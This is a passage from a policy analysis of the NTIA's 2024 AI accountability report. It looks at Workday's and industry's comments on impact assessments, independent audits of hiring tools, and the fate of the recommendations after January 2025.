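Industry's main reply was that assessments work because they are private. BSA argued that companies would examine their systems less thoroughly, and find fewer problems, if they had to publish the results (page 4). It said a company could instead certify that it had done an assessment, and give the assessment to a regulator who asked for it during an investigation.

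This argument has some merit, because an engineer who finds that a tool passes women at 70% of the rate for men will probably describe the problem more frankly in an internal document than in one a reporter might read. But BSA's compromise weakens the argument, since a company that expects an investigation already has reason to write carefully. The compromise also gives a regulator little basis for deciding whom to investigate, because a company that found no problems would publish the same certificate as one that found several. BSA did not consider having companies publish a short summary of results while keeping the full assessment private, which might have preserved much of the candor.

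Not every company took industry's side. *Our submission to the NTIA's AI accountability RFC*, from the AI company Imbue, argued that governments should not defer to industry on AI policy, because corporations have an interest in weakening the rules meant to restrain them. According to Goodman, the accounting firm PwC wanted companies to disclose either the outside assurance they had obtained or that they had done no accountability work. PwC sells assurance, so it would benefit from its proposal, much as self-assessment suits the companies that make the software.

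## NTIA's report of March 2024 and what followed

NTIA published its report on March 27, 2024, a little over nine months after the comment period closed. The agency accepted much of what business groups had said about the immaturity of AI auditing, but concluded that the government should require independent evaluations of some high-risk systems. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) called for more transparency, independent evaluations, and consequences for "imposing unacceptable risks or making unfounded claims".

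Goodman describes accountability as a chain in which companies document and disclose how their systems work, evaluators use that information to test the systems, and courts, regulators and customers act on the results. An impact assessment comes early in this chain. If a vendor records that its tool ranks women lower than men but nobody outside the company learns of it, courts, regulators and customers cannot act on the finding.

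### Where NTIA cited Workday

Goodman cites Workday's comment in four notes.

| Note | What she cites Workday for | Who else she cites |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | Duties should increase with risk | 19 others, including BSA, Salesforce and IEEE |
| 77 | Rules should focus on consequential decisions such as hiring | The Institute for Workplace Equality and HR Policy Association, on other problems with hiring tools |
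| 227 | Companies should assess their own systems, ideally using the NIST framework | IBM and Microsoft |
| 230 | Internal assessments are more mature than outside ones | BSA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and the trade groups TechNet and ITI |

She does not cite Workday in the chapters on liability, on lessons from other industries, or on what the government should do.

Note 77 supports a passage about an employer that uses AI "to assist in hiring decisions". In its June 2023 paper, Workday wanted the law to treat tools that assist a decision differently from tools that control it, so its own test might have excluded this employer's tool. In the same note, the Institute for Workplace Equality said that a developer may train a tool on an employer's current staff, but that applicants differ from those staff, and both the applicants and the job can change. The institute wanted developers to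 adjust the tool once they had enough data on applicants and hires, and an assessment written before launch would not help them much with that.

### The eight recommendations

NTIA made three recommendations for guidance, two for support and three for regulatory requirements. Federal agencies should:

1. write guidelines for AI audits and auditors;
2. standardize what companies disclose, perhaps with something like a nutrition label;
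3. study how existing liability rules apply to AI and where they need additions;
4. invest in test data, computing power, staff and international standards;
5. fund research on testing, on access for evaluators, and on tracing AI-generated content;
6. require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk systems "as needed";
7. build a central capacity for risks that cross sectors, which could include registries of high-risk systems, incidents and audits;
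8. require contractors, suppliers and grantees to adopt sound AI governance practices.

The third recommendation is relevant to lawsuits like Derek Mobley's. Goodman writes that people harmed by AI in hiring may struggle to bring a claim because they do not know, or cannot prove, that an AI system was involved. The Center for Democracy & Technology told NTIA that companies can also argue that civil rights laws do not cover them, because those laws were written for other kinds of organization. Workday was making a similar argument in court at the time, and Judge Lin partly rejected it that July.

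NTIA proposed bringing together legal experts and affected communities to consider such questions rather than trying to settle them itself, and it expected courts to work out much of the answer.

### Where NTIA agreed with Workday

NTIA agreed that duties should depend on risk, but it did not limit them to consequential decisions. It also considered how capable a system is, and it favored a "baseline plus" approach, in which every system meets some minimum standard and riskier ones must do more. The rules Workday had in mind would probably not cover a tool that only suggests interview questions, but under "baseline plus" its developer would still have some duties, perhaps only basic documentation.

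None of the eight recommendations adopts the controlling-factor test. NTIA wanted agencies to judge whether a system poses a high risk to rights or safety by looking at the context in which people use it, and a recruiter's role could presumably count. But Goodman lists human control among the subjects that commenters wanted evaluators to examine. An evaluator would then check whether the recruiter really reviews the applications, whereas under Workday's test the recruiter's involvement might mean no evaluation takes place.

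NTIA agreed that developers and deployers should each answer for what they control. It added that developers should tell deployers what a system is for, and that deployers should report back on any changes they made and on the system's actual effects. In the earlier example of a recruiter who reads only the top 40 of 400 applications, the employer could tell the developer where the recruiter stops. The developer could then test who reaches the top 40 instead of comparing average ranks.

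NTIA also supported faster work on technical standards, but was concerned that industry dominates the process of writing them. It calculated that buying the standards commenters had mentioned would cost over $1,700, which is trivial for Workday but may not be for a small workers' group. Goodman also points out that a standard can explain how to measure a risk without setting the level at which it becomes unacceptable, so a company can follow the standard and still have an unacceptable product. She concludes that setting such limits takes separate legal requirements.

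As part of the standards work, the Labor Department's Office of Disability Employment Policy was helping to adapt the NIST framework into a guide for employers on using AI in recruitment without excluding people with disabilities.

NTIA's recommendation on federal contracts was the closest to Workday's policy paper. Workday had wanted agencies to require vendors that sell them high-risk tools to follow the NIST framework. NTIA's version covered more organizations, including grantees, and was not limited to high-risk tools. But it was less specific about what these organizations must do, requiring them to use standards and risk management practices "recognized by federal agencies, as applicable", which could include the NIST framework. NTIA also wanted the government to prefer suppliers that allow access to their systems and freedom to evaluate them, neither of which the NIST framework requires.

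### Where NTIA disagreed: audits

Goodman accepts the main factual claim for which she cites Workday in note 230. She writes that internal evaluations were "more mature and robust" than independent ones and suited many companies. A company has better access to its own system, and its assessment can give an outside evaluator a starting point.

But she also concludes that self-assessments are "unlikely to be sufficient". Other fields have found outside checks necessary, and companies may be more forgiving of themselves than outsiders would be. She grants BSA's point that companies may examine themselves less rigorously if they expect to publish the results. This strengthens the case for audits, because if an assessment works best in private, applicants and regulators need other evidence that the tool is fair.

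NTIA recommended mandatory independent evaluation or certification for some high-risk systems, in some cases both before release and regularly afterward. It did not adopt BSA's proposal to require internal impact assessments instead of independent audits.

NTIA partly answered the complaint that auditors lacked standards by pointing out that an auditor can check whether a system does what its maker claims, even if the profession hasn't agreed on what makes a system fair. Suppose a vendor claims that its tool finds 90% of the skills listed in job applications. An auditor has people mark 4,000 skills in a sample of applications, and the tool finds 3,200 of them, or 80%, so the vendor's claim is false. Consumer protection law already gives regulators ways to act on false claims.

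A vendor can pass this kind of audit by claiming very little. If the vendor never claimed that its tool finds women's skills as reliably as men's, the auditor might not check this. NTIA therefore wanted audits to also apply criteria that don't depend on the vendor's claims, covering risk management, data quality, communication and internal controls. Where no agreed standard existed, auditors would have to disclose their methods so that others could judge them.

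NTIA conceded that requiring audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible, and that some requirements might have to start later. This concession resembled Workday's objection to "premature" mandates, but Workday wanted standards to come before requirements, while NTIA thought that requirements, which it called "forcing functions", would speed up the development of standards and auditors.

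The evidence for NTIA's view came mainly from other fields. Audits of companies' environmental and social records became more standardized as investors demanded clarity and governments required or encouraged better reporting. But Goodman also quotes researchers who warn that such certifications can become "cheap talk" when it is unclear what the auditor is checking. Early mandatory audits of hiring tools could have the same problem. A requirement would probably create demand for auditors, but demand alone would not make the audits good.

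Some commenters suggested ways to combine internal assessment, which Workday favored, with outside checks. Under one suggestion, public companies would assess their controls over AI risk every year, and an auditor would attest to the assessment. Goodman lists this idea as worth considering, but NTIA did not formally recommend it. It could have applied to Workday, which is a public company.

Goodman also suggests ways to limit the cost of audits and the exposure of private data. Auditors could build on a company's internal work and run specific queries on a system without receiving all the data behind it. For example, an auditor might request the shares of men and women whom a tool rated "good" or better, without seeing any applications.

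### Whether hiring tools would have been covered

NTIA left agencies to decide which systems need an audit, so the requirement might not have covered Workday's products. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024), Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA, said the government should require audits of the highest-risk systems, such as those that directly affect physical safety or health.

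Hiring was still a likely candidate. NTIA's definition of high risk included harm to people's rights, and Goodman uses hiring discrimination as an example of a risk that needs its own audit criteria. She also mentions that BBB National Programs, a nonprofit that runs industry certification schemes, had already written principles and certification procedures for AI in recruitment. An agency that wanted to start with hiring could have built on these.

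In ITIF's *NTIA Calls for Independent Audits of AI Systems in New Accountability Report* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation objected to the recommendations, arguing that American businesses should be hiring more AI developers and engineers, not more auditors and lawyers. Omaar preferred voluntary frameworks because they adapt faster as AI changes, which is an advantage over a law that names particular tests. But an employer can ignore the inconvenient parts of a voluntary framework, and a rejected applicant has no way to object. Omaar's criticism would also be stronger against a general audit requirement than against one for high-risk systems.

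### Agreement is not influence

The report's notes do not support the conclusion that Workday's comment influenced NTIA, despite the points on which the two agreed. Without Workday's comment, Goodman would still have had 19 filers to cite for matching duties to risk, and four for the maturity of internal assessments. The NIST framework and the EU's proposed AI Act had taken a risk-based approach before NTIA asked for comments. By the time the report appeared, the White House had also issued an executive order on AI and draft rules for federal agencies, and NTIA drew on both.

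The evidence of influence would be stronger if NTIA had adopted an unusual proposal and credited it to Workday. Workday's controlling-factor test was unusual, but NTIA did not adopt it. NTIA's recommendation on federal contracts resembles the request in Workday's paper, but Goodman credits the National AI Advisory Committee and cites Microsoft for a similar idea.

Workday had contact with NTIA outside the docket. Birbal, writing for HR Policy Association, announced a webinar on AI for June 26, 2023, two weeks after the comment deadline. The panelists were to include Travis Hall of NTIA, Workday's global chief technology officer Dave Sohigian, and an IBM executive. Public panels are a normal part of policy work, and this one is not evidence that Workday changed anyone's mind.

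The comment may have had some smaller effect. Goodman chose to quote Workday on consequential decisions, and opponents of regulation have a harder time dismissing the risk of harm from hiring tools when a company that sells them has acknowledged it.

### The federal recommendations after January 2025

NTIA could only advise, so its recommendations depended on other agencies and on Congress. It had called them "a natural follow-on" to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. NTIA had also wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with less emphasis on safety.

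Impact assessments survived better than audits. In April 2025 the White House budget office replaced the Biden administration's rules on federal agencies' own use of AI, but still told agencies to write impact assessments for "high-impact" systems. These are systems whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The new rules combine a risk category, an assessment and a test of how much the output matters, which is fairly close to what Workday wanted in 2023. But they apply to the government's own systems, not to private employers that screen applicants.

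In March 2024 NTIA recommended new requirements for AI companies. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and NTIA to set conditions that would deny some broadband funding to states that had them.

### Workday's position since 2023

Workday has mostly kept to its June 2023 position. It has worked on state bills as well as federal policy. In August 2024, Laufer again argued for separate duties for developers and deployers. In its comment on California's automated-decision rules, Workday supported assessments but asked for a narrower scope.

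Which tools to cover became a central issue in the privacy rules that California completed in September 2025. Earlier drafts had covered tools that substantially facilitate a human decision, but the final rules on automated decisions cover only tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Many businesses had wanted narrower rules, so the change is no better evidence of Workday's influence than NTIA's report is.

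The final rules include a test for whether a human is really involved, which Workday's 2023 paper lacked. The person must know how to interpret the tool's output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employer could probably meet that test for the eight applicants whom the recruiter interviewed in the earlier example, but would have more trouble meeting it for the 360 whose applications nobody opened.

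In court, Workday has relied on a similar distinction between its software and the people who use it.
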